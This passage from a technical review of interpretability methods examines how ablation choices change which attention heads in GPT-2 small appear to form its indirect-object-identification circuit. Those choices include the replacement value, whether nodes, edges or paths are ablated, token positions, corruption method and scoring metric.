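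(The paper prints this as log 0.5, which would be negative.) If a researcher instead runs the model on $x$ but inserts the component's output from $x'$, the model outputs (0, 1). The right answer then has a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite. The component carries the same information in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the choice of replacement.

If the two inputs were equally common, resample ablation would draw the wrong one about half the time, making the loss infinite. The other draws would do no harm, but the average loss would still be infinite.

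Replacing head 9.9's output in GPT-2 small with its output from a prompt about Alice and Bob may push the model towards "Alice" at the end of a sentence about Mary and John. This counts as damage under KL divergence, but it may hardly change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which doesn't involve "Alice". The measured damage therefore depends on the metric as well as the replacement.

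For the S-inhibition heads, the effect of the replacement output does show up in the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from prompts in which the two people had traded roles, the logit difference fell to −3.16. Losing the information should only leave the model unable to choose between the names, with a logit difference near zero. Removing the S-inhibition heads from the published circuit by mean ablation gave about that result, 0.24. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, since the first used the full model and the second used only the circuit, but a strong preference for the wrong name is hard to explain by lost information alone.

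### The proof that optimal ablation has the lowest loss

Li and Janson measure a component's importance by how far its ablation moves the model's predictions, on average, from the original ones. For a fixed replacement $a$, this loss is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, KL\big(M(X) \parallel M_h(X, a)\big).$$

They prove that no total ablation can have a lower loss than optimal ablation. The argument is short:

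1. A total ablation replaces the head's output with some value $A$, which may be random but is independent of the prompt. For zero and mean ablation, $A$ is always the same. For resample ablation, it varies.
2. Because $A$ is independent of the prompt, the prompts that happen to receive a particular value $a$ are a fair sample of $D$. Their average loss is therefore $g(a)$.
3. The method's overall loss is the average of $g(A)$ over all the values that it might use.
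4. By definition, $a^*$ makes $g$ as small as possible. Every term in the average is at least $g(a^*)$, so the average is too:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \geq g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The second step fails if the replacement depends on the prompt, so the proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or Wang and colleagues' mean over prompts from the same template. Either could in principle beat the best constant. The proof also assumes the exact minimum, while gradient descent only finds an approximation. In the circuit experiments, Li and Janson use one constant for all positions, but their mean has a different value at each position, so the proof doesn't guarantee that optimal ablation does better than mean ablation there.

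The mathematical result nearly restates the definition. The claim that the lowest loss is the right measure of importance is more debatable. Li and Janson argue that if two methods both remove all information about the prompt and one does more harm, the extra harm can't be due to the missing information. They attribute the whole difference, $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, to insertion.

This is a good argument against treating all the damage from zero or resample ablation as evidence of a head's importance. But it doesn't make $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ a pure measure of deletion, and Li and Janson don't claim that it does. In the two-input example, optimal ablation reaches a loss of log 2 only if some value of the component makes the model hedge. If every possible value points firmly to one input or the other, even the best constant will sometimes push the model toward the wrong prediction. Li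 and Janson also concede that they have no entirely precise definition of importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is correct.

### Results for single components

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately, using six replacement values. They treated counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods because its matched prompts avoid most conflicts with the rest of the model. They then checked how closely each other method's ranking of the 156 components matched the counterfactual ranking.

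| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Zero ablation is the outlier, which fits Wang and colleagues' complaint that it was noisy. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant instead of zero removes about 89% of the loss seen under zero ablation. If Li and Janson are right about the cause, most of what zero ablation measures is unrelated to the information a component carries about the prompt.

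The mean over IOI prompts and the mean over three-name prompts gave almost the same correlation and average loss. Wang and colleagues' reason for preferring three-name prompts is still sound in principle, but the fact that some name repeats does not seem to account for much of the loss when only one component is ablated. This comparison doesn't test their other precaution, averaging within a template, because both of Li and Janson's means mix templates.

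For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation is 88.9% of the loss under counterfactual ablation. But the mean loss is 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation, more than eight times as high. A minority of components must therefore have much larger losses under counterfactual ablation, and the published tables do not identify them. In their slides, Li and Janson argue that most of the loss comes from insertion, because counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but does more harm. The means support this, but for a typical component the difference is only about a tenth.

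The argument also uses "information" narrowly, to mean whatever distinguishes one IOI prompt from another. A constant can't carry that, but it can preserve a fact that is true of all IOI prompts, such as that a name repeats. A three-name counterfactual removes that fact. Some of optimal ablation's advantage could therefore come from keeping useful information rather than from keeping out misleading information. The near-tie between the two means suggests that this effect is small for single components, although it could be larger when many are ablated at once.

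A correlation of 0.907 suggests that the two methods would produce similar lists of heads, but doesn't guarantee it. Most of the 156 components have little to do with IOI, so much of the correlation probably reflects the order of components that no one would include. The methods could still disagree about borderline heads such as 9.0 and 11.9.

### Results for circuits

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once, so any harm from misleading replacement values can accumulate. Li and Janson represent GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges and search for small sets of edges that preserve the model's predictions while the other edges carry replacement values. They repeat the search for four kinds of replacement, using their own gradient-based method and existing algorithms.

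With 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The advantage was even larger for smaller circuits. Each circuit was found separately under its own type of ablation, so these gaps reflect differences in the edges kept as well as in the replacement values.

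Li and Janson attribute the poor results for resample ablation to mismatched templates. A replacement from another template puts information about the wrong word at almost every position. Results on a second task, Greater-Than, support this explanation. In that task, the model completes sentences like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a plausible year, and all the prompts share one template. In circuits of a few hundred edges, the resample loss was about nine times the counterfactual loss for IOI (1.779 against 0.191), but less than three times for Greater-Than (0.056 against 0.021). Resampling within a template would probably give much better results on IOI than Li and Janson's version does.

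Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with the same number of edges as the published one had a loss only 29% lower. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the published one and losses 84–85% lower. The published circuit therefore appears fairly close to the best available only under optimal ablation.

Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues built their circuit by carefully studying the mechanism, so it arguably contains the important components, and a good method should give it a high score. But the circuit is a questionable standard, because it failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' own completeness tests. Another possible explanation is that fitted constants make up for some of what a circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between good and mediocre circuits.

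These results don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' figure of 87%, which came from scoring the circuit by logit difference and replacing ablated outputs with averages from matching templates. Li and Janson used KL divergence and different replacement values.

Li and Janson report edge counts and losses for these circuits, but neither their main text nor their appendices list the heads that each type of ablation kept. Their study is good evidence that the replacement value changes a circuit's score and which circuit scores best. It doesn't show whether a particular head, such as 0.10 or 9.0, is kept under one method and dropped under another.

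### Could the fitted constants be doing the work?

One objection to optimal ablation is that gradient descent adjusts the constants to reproduce the model's behaviour on IOI prompts, so a circuit might score well because of the constants and not because of the heads it contains. The circuit experiments use 64 fitted numbers for each head and 768 for each MLP. The total is about 18,400, which is small compared with the model's 124 million parameters but not negligible.

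Li and Janson themselves warn that the constants could act like fine-tuning, making unrelated parts of the model do the task, or could activate a mechanism that the model has but doesn't normally use for IOI.

Their reply to the first is that a constant only takes computation away. It can't look at the prompt, so it can't work out which name to predict, and any processing of the names has to happen in the parts of the model that remain. To check this, they compared circuits found by their search with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges:

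| Ablation | Average loss of random circuits | Loss of optimised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

The random circuits had a loss about 15 times as high as the optimised circuit's, which suggests that training the constants is not enough to make just any set of edges perform the task. To save time, Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 batches of prompts in this comparison, instead of the usual 10,000. They report that in a smaller test, further training tended not to help the random circuits much.

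This seems to rule out the strong version of the objection, but the table also shows that constants help even random circuits, which there is no reason to expect to contain the right mechanism. Their loss was 40% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation. One plausible explanation is that a constant can make names in general more likely, which would reduce the KL divergence without helping the model choose between the two people in the sentence.

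Random circuits are also an easy test to pass. Choosing which components to list usually requires answering a narrower question, such as whether a circuit with most of the right heads needs one more. A constant that can't make a random circuit perform well might still compensate for a single missing head, particularly if that head's contribution is similar on every prompt. A more direct test would be to remove one known head from a good circuit, refit the constants, and measure how much of the lost performance they recover.

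Li and Janson reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms if the task is sufficiently complex, because the redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is less convincing for IOI than it might be for other tasks, because the eight backup name movers show that GPT-2 small has at least some redundancy here. Constants chosen to keep the loss low could make more use of these heads than the intact model does, and a search using those constants might then list a backup head in place of a name mover.

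## Ablating heads, edges or paths, and at which token positions

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher has to decide where to apply it. The value can replace a head's output for every component that reads that output, for just one of them, or along a single path from the input to the prediction. The replacement can apply at every token position or only at some.

### What each kind of ablation cuts

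In the published circuit, the S-inhibition head 7.3 influences the query of the name mover 9.9 at END, so that 9.9 attends to "Mary" and not to "John".

Node ablation of head 7.3 replaces the head's output in the residual stream, so every later component receives the replacement. This changes 150 connections: the query, key and value inputs of the 48 heads in layers 8 to 11, the inputs of five MLPs, and the logits.

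Edge ablation can change just one of these connections, such as the one from 7.3 to 9.9's query. The key and value inputs of 9.9 still receive 7.3's real output, and so does every other component. Information from 7.3 can still reach 9.9's query indirectly, for example through head 8.10.

Path ablation, which Miller and colleagues call branch ablation, cuts one complete route from input to output, such as the route from the second "John" through heads 0.1 and 7.3 and the query of 9.9 to the logits. The researcher rewrites the model as a tree in which every route has its own copy of each component it passes through. Only the copies on the chosen route then receive the replacement.

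| Route | Node ablation of 7.3 | Edge ablation, 7.3 to 9.9's query | Path ablation of the first route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 7.3 → 9.9's query → logits | cut | cut | cut |
| 5.5 → 7.3 → 9.9's query → logits | cut | cut | intact |
| 0.1 → 7.3 → 9.9's query → 10.7 → logits | cut | cut | intact |
| 0.1 → 7.3 → 8.10 → 9.9's query → logits | cut | intact | intact |
| 0.1 → 7.3 → 10.0's query → logits | cut | intact | intact |

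Path ablation is the most precise of the three, but there are far too many paths to test one by one. In each layer, a path can skip the attention heads or enter one of 12 heads through one of three inputs, which gives 37 options. It can then pass through the MLP or skip it, which doubles the number to 74. Over 12 layers, that gives 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths before separating token positions. Miller and colleagues left path ablation out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

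Wang and colleagues used path patching in their search, which Miller and colleagues classify as edge ablation. Despite its name, the method as used there did not cut complete paths.

Wang and colleagues' 87% came from node ablation, which left every connection between the 26 heads in place. These heads form 295 pairs in different layers, which gives 885 possible connections if query, key and value count separately. The published account includes only a fraction of these, so the test also kept connections outside it, such as the direct ones from the previous-token heads to the name movers.

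### Where in the sentence a head counts

The 2022 study defines a node as a head at one token position, such as 9.9 at END. Wang and colleagues can therefore describe their 26 heads as 1.1% of all head-position pairs, although 26 is 18% of the model's 144 heads.

A test that uses these positions keeps 9.9's real output at END and replaces it at the other thirteen tokens of the Mary and John sentence, while a test that ignores positions keeps it at all fourteen. Both tests replace the output of heads outside the circuit at every token. The position-specific test is stricter because it also checks that a circuit head does nothing important elsewhere in the sentence.

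### Destroying the signal or restoring it

The ablations so far start from an IOI prompt and remove information. A researcher can also start from a three-name prompt and insert outputs from the matching IOI prompt to see whether the preference for the right name appears. Either direction can target the circuit or everything outside it, so Miller and colleagues distinguish four tests:

| Model runs on | Inserted outputs come from | Inserted into | Expected result if the circuit is right |
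|---|---|---|---|
| IOI prompt | three-name prompt | the circuit | the preference disappears |
| three-name prompt | IOI prompt | the circuit | the preference appears |
| IOI prompt | three-name prompt | everything else | the preference survives |
| three-name prompt | IOI prompt | everything else | the preference stays absent |

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test is of the third kind, with averages in place of single outputs.

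Ablating a head and restoring it can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, ablating one has no effect, but restoring one brings back the whole behaviour. If the model needs both heads, ablating one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect.

Whether a search ablates heads or restores them could affect which heads make the list. Ablating all three name movers does the full model little harm, but restoring their normal outputs in a three-name run would probably have a large effect, because they write the name directly to the logits. The backup name movers do little of this copying in an intact run, so restoring their normal outputs should have less effect, and a search that only restored signals might miss some of them.

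Restoring a whole head is also a poor test of its connections. If a researcher takes head 7.3's output on an IOI prompt and inserts it into a run on a three-name prompt, every later component can receive it, including those that the circuit doesn't connect to 7.3. Miller and colleagues recommend running the IOI prompt and ablating all the edges outside the proposed circuit, which confines the signal to that circuit.

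### Re-testing the published circuit

Miller and colleagues did this for the 2022 circuit. They kept the circuit fixed and varied the test, ablating either nodes or edges, with or without the specified positions. As replacements, they used either the mean over 100 three-name prompts or the output on a single one. Their score for a prompt $x$ is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

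$$100 \times \frac{F(x)_{\text{IO}} - F(x)_{\text{S}}}{M(x)_{\text{IO}} - M(x)_{\text{S}}},$$

where $F(x)$ and $M(x)$ are the logits of the ablated model and the full model. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one.

Three further comparisons used node-level mean ablation at specified positions. They covered the two name orders, the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and two ways of averaging the results.

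| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| replace with one three-name prompt instead of the mean | lower (p = 0.00001 for nodes, not significant for edges) |
| ignore the specified positions | lower |
| use BABA prompts instead of ABBA | higher |
| average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| average the percentages instead of the logit differences | much higher |

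The edge-level test at the specified positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, since their circuit includes both connections and positions. The median score in this test was well over 100%, and Miller and colleagues put the typical result at close to 150%, which is further from the full model's 100% than 87% is. Some of the connections the circuit omits must therefore reduce the logit difference in the intact model.

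The negative name movers could explain part of the excess, but probably not all of it. They lower the right name's logit and might depend on inputs that the circuit omits. However, removing both from the circuit raised its logit difference to only 114% of the full model's, well short of 150%. The comparison is rough because that was a node-level test.

Miller and colleagues describe the less specific test as ablating "at every token position", but also as not distinguishing between positions in the circuit. If this means that the 26 heads keep their real outputs throughout the sentence, the test leaves more of the model intact, so its lower score is odd. The listed heads would then have to do something at the additional positions that works against the right answer or conflicts with the replacement values around them. Miller and colleagues do not investigate which heads are responsible.

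The score also rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts in the mean. According to Miller and colleagues, the 2022 study used only about seven prompts per template. They suggest that averaging over more prompts removes more of the traces of particular names, which push the model towards specific wrong answers. The 87% therefore partly reflects the sample size.

### Two ways to average the same results

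Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. Miller and colleagues also tried computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. Two made-up prompts show how far apart the answers can be:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
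| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | |

The circuit appears slightly too weak if we take the ratio of the means (2 / 2.25, or 89%), but much too strong if we take the mean of the ratios (137.5%).

The two methods give different weights to the prompts. If $m_i$ is the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ is the circuit's, then

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{m_i}{\sum_k m_k}\right) \frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

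The ratio of means is therefore also an average of the percentages, but it weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 has eight times the weight of prompt 2. The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, which makes it very sensitive to prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the percentage for that prompt is 10,000%.

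*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* describes running GPT-2 small on about nine million sentences, covering every combination of names, places and objects in the BABA templates. The model failed for a noticeable fraction of the names and did particularly badly with "Lisa". When the full model prefers the wrong name, the denominator is negative, so a circuit that gets the answer right receives a negative score.

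This helps explain the most extreme results in Miller and colleagues' re-test, where a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. But a few tiny denominators can't explain why the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, also stretched up to 50%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have a low variance as well as a good mean, since otherwise researchers may have selected heads whose errors cancel. The errors on the made-up prompts partly cancel too. The circuit is off by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.5 on the second, but the mean logit differences are only 0.25 apart.

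### Testing whole paths with causal scrubbing

Some researchers have tested the circuit at the level of complete paths without testing each path separately. The algorithm in *Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), starts from a hypothesis about which paths matter, replaces the activations on all other paths with activations from different inputs, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

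Alexandre Variengien, a lead author of the 2022 IOI study, later applied this method to the published circuit. He gave the circuit's own paths the correct prompt. All other paths received a prompt from the same template with random names for the subject and the indirect object. He ran two versions on 100 examples each:

| What the hypothesis allows | Mean logit difference | Share of the full model's |
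|---|---|---|
| paths between the circuit's heads, passing through any MLP | 1.854 | 50% |
| only direct connections between the circuit's heads, with wider access to the input at selected points | 0.831 | 22% |

In the first version, Variengien separated the heads' query, key and value inputs and their token positions, as the circuit diagram does. He did not restrict the MLPs, because the 2022 study had made no claims about them. The second version removes the MLPs from the connections between heads, although some of the circuit's inputs still receive information through all the paths from the original words. The drop from 50% to 22% suggests that the MLPs contribute substantially to the connections between the listed heads, which fits the earlier finding that the model fails at IOI without any MLPs after the first.

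The results vary greatly between prompts. In the first version, the standard deviation was 2.127, larger than the mean, and Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model. But with 100 examples, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.21, so the gap between 50% and 87% is too large to be sampling noise.

Variengien gives two reasons for the lower score. First, replacing activations with those from another prompt does more damage here than replacing them with a mean. Second, causal scrubbing selects paths, while the original test selected nodes. The circuit connects the induction heads at S2 to the name movers at END only through the S-inhibition heads. The original test still allowed a name mover to read the induction heads' real output directly, but causal scrubbing prevents this.

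The second reason is hard to reconcile with Miller and colleagues' edge-level result, because they also cut the connections outside the circuit and their score went up. The two experiments differ in several ways besides ablating edges or paths. Miller and colleagues took replacements from three-name prompts, while Variengien randomised the two names, and the two studies also combined results across prompts differently. A comparison that changed only the unit of ablation would be needed to find out why the circuit scores well above the full model in one test and at half the full model's score in the other.

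Variengien still thought the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for explaining the model's high logit difference. But he concluded that many other paths also matter and that the explanation was less complete than he had inferred from the faithfulness score.

### Searching position by position

Both re-tests evaluate a finished list. They can show that the 26 heads and their proposed connections match the model poorly under some conditions, but a score of 50% or 150% doesn't identify which head to add or drop. Miller and colleagues suggest that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges. This is plausible, but confirming it requires repeating the search under the new conditions.

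Some form of search over token positions existed before ACDC. Conmy's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes a prototype that starts at END and follows each attention head's inputs back to earlier positions. ACDC itself ablates each edge at all positions together.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with ignoring positions and summing an edge's effects across them. The first is that opposite effects can cancel. If an edge raises the logit difference by 0.8 at END and lowers it by 0.7 at S2, the total is only 0.1, and a cut-off of 0.15 would exclude it. The second is that small effects can add up. An edge with an effect of 0.02 at each of fourteen positions has a total of 0.28, so it would rank above an edge with a single effect of 0.25 at END, although the edge with the single effect is more likely to do something specific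 to the task.

To see how much this matters for IOI, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges using edge attribution patching. This method uses the gradient of the score to estimate the effect of replacing an edge's value, so it doesn't need a separate run for each edge. They combined the estimates in different ways and compared the top edges in each ranking. As a control, they used the same method on different subsets of the data.

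| Edges compared | Differ because of cancellation | Control | Differ because of many small effects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Roughly 55 of the about 325 edges in the top 1% change depending on how positions are added up. The difference is largest among the highest-ranked edges, which a small circuit would keep.

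The position-aware search scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which a head moves information between positions, such as from S2 to END. This increases the graph to about 590,000 edges. Prompts differ in length, so Haklay and colleagues group the tokens by role, for example "IO", "S1" or "the first action". They run separate searches for ABBA and BABA prompts, because a shared set of roles would have to combine IO and S1. The search starts from the logits at END and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit. Finally, it removes anything with no connection back to the input.

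In the main comparison, on ABBA prompts, position-aware circuits needed far fewer edges than ordinary ones to match the model's top prediction equally often. Part of this advantage comes from how edges are counted. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one, so the same connection adds more to its edge count. Still, the result suggests that many of an ordinary circuit's edges are unnecessary at most positions.

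Haklay and colleagues publish faithfulness curves for these circuits but don't list the heads included at each position. Their rankings show that positions affect which edges a search selects, but a head can lose several edges and remain in the circuit through another edge. Heads with effects of opposite signs are the most likely to enter or leave the circuit depending on what is ablated and at which positions. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are good candidates because an edge-level search can score their helpful and harmful routes separately.

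## How the choice of score changes which heads count

After replacing a head's output, a researcher has to measure how much the model's predictions changed. GPT-2 small produces 50,257 logits at END, and there are several ways to reduce them to a single score. A head can have a large effect on one score and none on another, so the choice of score helps determine which heads appear to matter.

### Four scores and what they miss

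Let $\ell_t$ be the logit of token $t$ at END, and let $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ be its probabilities in the full and ablated models, respectively.

| Score | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $\ell_{IO} - \ell_S$ | changes that affect both names equally, and changes to any other token |
| IO probability | $e^{\ell_{IO}} / \sum_t e^{\ell_t}$ | how the other tokens share the remaining probability, and most changes when the value is already near 0 or 1 |
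| KL divergence | $\sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$ | whether a change helps or hurts the right answer |
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which the IO name wins | any change that doesn't alter the winner |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of prompts on which the IO name has a higher logit than the S name, while top-token accuracy is the share on which the IO name has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. On the same prompts, top-token accuracy can't exceed pairwise accuracy, because whenever the IO name has the highest logit overall, it also has a higher logit than the S name.

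A made-up vocabulary of three tokens (IO, S and one other word) shows how the scores come apart. Suppose the full model gives them logits of 3, 0 and 3, and one head adds 1 to the logits of both names. Removing that head leaves logits of 2, −1 and 3. The logit difference is still 3, but the IO probability falls from 0.49 to 0.27, and the KL divergence is

$$0.488 \log\frac{0.488}{0.265} + 0.024 \log\frac{0.024}{0.013} + 0.488 \log\frac{0.488}{0.721} \approx 0.12 \text{ nats}$$

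(a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Here is the same calculation for two other heads:

| What the removed head did | Logits after removal | Logit difference | IO probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | 3, 0, 3 | 3 | 0.49 | 0 |
| added 1 to both names | 2, −1, 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| added 1 to the IO name only | 2, 0, 3 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| took 1 from the IO name | 4, 0, 3 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

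The head that boosts both names is irrelevant when scored by logit difference, but almost as important as the head that boosts only the right name when scored by IO probability. KL divergence is the same for all three heads, although one of them pushes the model away from the right answer. Pairwise accuracy is perfect in every row.

Logit difference and IO probability can diverge in the same way on GPT-2 small's real predictions. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts that mentioned the subject a third time. The mean logit difference barely changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the mean IO probability rose from 0.49 to 0.59. The S name had little probability to begin with, so most of the gain must have come from other words. When the added sentence repeated the IO name instead, the logit difference fell by about two thirds, to 1.23, while the IO probability fell by only about a quarter,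 to 0.36.

### Which heads each score detects

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the score affects the list of heads by repeating one simple search of GPT-2 small under different conditions. They restored heads instead of ablating them. In each run, they gave the model a corrupted IOI prompt, replaced one head's output at every token position with its output from the original prompt, and measured how far the predictions recovered. They did this for every head and averaged the results over 500 prompts.

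The two methods of corrupting the prompts both change S2. A name swap replaces S2 with the IO name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is still a valid IOI prompt, but the right answer is now "John". The other method adds random noise, scaled to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, to the embedding of S2.

Zhang and Nanda compared three scores. With subscripts for the original, corrupted and restored runs, the effect of restoring a head is

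$$P_{\text{rest}}(IO) - P_{\text{corr}}(IO)$$

for probability,

$$\frac{LD_{\text{rest}} - LD_{\text{corr}}}{LD_{\text{orig}} - LD_{\text{corr}}}$$

for logit difference, and

$$KL(P_{\text{orig}} \parallel P_{\text{corr}}) - KL(P_{\text{orig}} \parallel P_{\text{rest}})$$

for KL divergence. The last formula can be negative, unlike KL divergence itself. A negative value means that restoring the head moved the predictions further from the original ones, so this version can detect harmful heads.

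A head counts as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. This rule compares heads with each other and doesn't test whether an effect differs from zero. A few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation, which makes it harder for other heads to qualify.

| Corruption of S2 | Score | Heads detected as helpful | Heads detected as harmful |
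|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name swap | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Name swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

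Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appear in every row. Changing the score adds or removes only head 11.10 with the name swap, but heads 0.10, 3.0, 8.10 and 9.9 with noise.

All nine heads in the table belong to the published circuit, but the circuit's other 17 heads are missing from it. The missing heads include two of the three name movers (9.6 and 10.0), head 7.3, both previous-token heads and all the backup name movers. The search missed these heads whichever score it used. Zhang and Nanda conclude that restoring single heads isn't enough to find the whole circuit, and that path patching and manual inspection are also necessary.

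### Why probability can miss the negative name movers

The negative name mover 11.10 drops out when the score is probability because a probability can't fall below zero. After the name swap, the model gives the original IO name a probability of only 0.03 on average, so restoring a head can't lower it by more than 0.03. Across all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the cut-off for harmful heads at

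$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027.$$

A harmful head therefore has to remove about nine tenths of the remaining probability to qualify. Head 10.7 reached the cut-off, but head 11.10 missed it with an effect of −0.022.

Noise leaves the IO name with a probability of 0.13, so a harmful head can lower it more. Lowering the IO logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.13 by about 0.08, but a probability of 0.03 by only 0.02. Unlike probability, which cannot fall below 0, the logit difference has no lower limit.

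Zhang and Nanda tested this explanation with stronger corruptions. In one, they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original IO name to 0.0005. In another pair of experiments, they left S2 alone and corrupted S1 and IO, either with new names or with noise. They detected these negative name movers:

| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
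|---|---|---|---|
| S2 swapped for the IO name | both | 10.7 only | both |
| Noise on S2 | both | both | both |
| New names for S1 and IO | both | neither | neither |
| Noise on S1 and IO | both | neither | neither |
| Three unrelated names | both | neither | not tested |

Logit difference is the only score that found both negative heads every time. The explanation fits the results for probability, but KL divergence's misses are harder to account for. KL divergence grows without limit as the IO probability approaches zero, so it lacks the floor that probability has at zero. The name movers may have had such large effects in these experiments that the negative heads fell short of two standard deviations. Zhang and Nanda discuss the misses only for probability.

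### What the corruption adds to the result

Noise also made the duplicate-token head 0.10 look harmful by probability and KL divergence, apparently in error, since Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. Under noise, the head mostly loses its usual attention from S2 to S1. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks its normal behaviour.

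Similar signs appear later in the model. The name movers usually attend more to the IO name (with an attention weight of 0.58 in these experiments). After a name swap, they attend more to the other name instead, as they should. Under noise, they split their attention between the IO name (0.26) and S1 (0.21).

Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered 104% of the logit difference lost to a name swap, but only 49% of the difference lost to noise. If the noise had removed only the information about which name repeats, restoring these heads should have worked about equally well in both cases. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend name swaps where possible, though they call their evidence tentative.

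The choice of tokens to corrupt affects the list at least as much as the choice of score. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead of S2, they detected all three name movers with every combination of corruption method and score except one. When they substituted new names and scored by probability, they detected only 9.9. They also no longer detected any S-inhibition heads after corrupting S1 and IO.

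The published account of the circuit suggests why. After a swap at S2, both "Mary" and "John" are still in the sentence, so an S-inhibition head can restore the right answer by redirecting the name movers' attention. If new names replace S1 and IO, "Mary" is gone and redirecting attention only makes the name movers copy a new name instead, so only a head whose stored output contains "Mary" can restore the right answer.

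*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends narrow changes while exploring, because they help show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, it recommends prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit depends on. A list based on a single narrow corruption could leave out a whole class of heads, whichever score is used.

### Doing the task or matching the model

A study that searches for a circuit also needs a target. It can look for a circuit that does the task well, or for one that behaves like the full model. If $C(X)$ and $M(X)$ are the predictions of the circuit and the full model on prompt $X$, $Y$ is the right answer, and $L$ is a loss that measures the distance between a prediction and its target, these two aims amount to minimising

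$$\mathbb{E}[L(C(X), Y)] \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}[L(C(X), M(X))].$$

The difference matters most for heads that make the right answer less likely. Li and Janson point out that a circuit can do a task better than the full model, because the model may trade some performance on one kind of text for better performance on others. A search for the best task performance could therefore leave out mechanisms that shape the model's predictions. Matching the full model favors keeping those mechanisms, because no circuit can match the full model better than the model itself does.

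Li and Janson don't name any heads, but their description fits the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, because removing those two raised the published circuit's logit difference above the full model's. A search for the highest logit difference would therefore exclude them, even though logit difference detects them most reliably when heads are tested one at a time.

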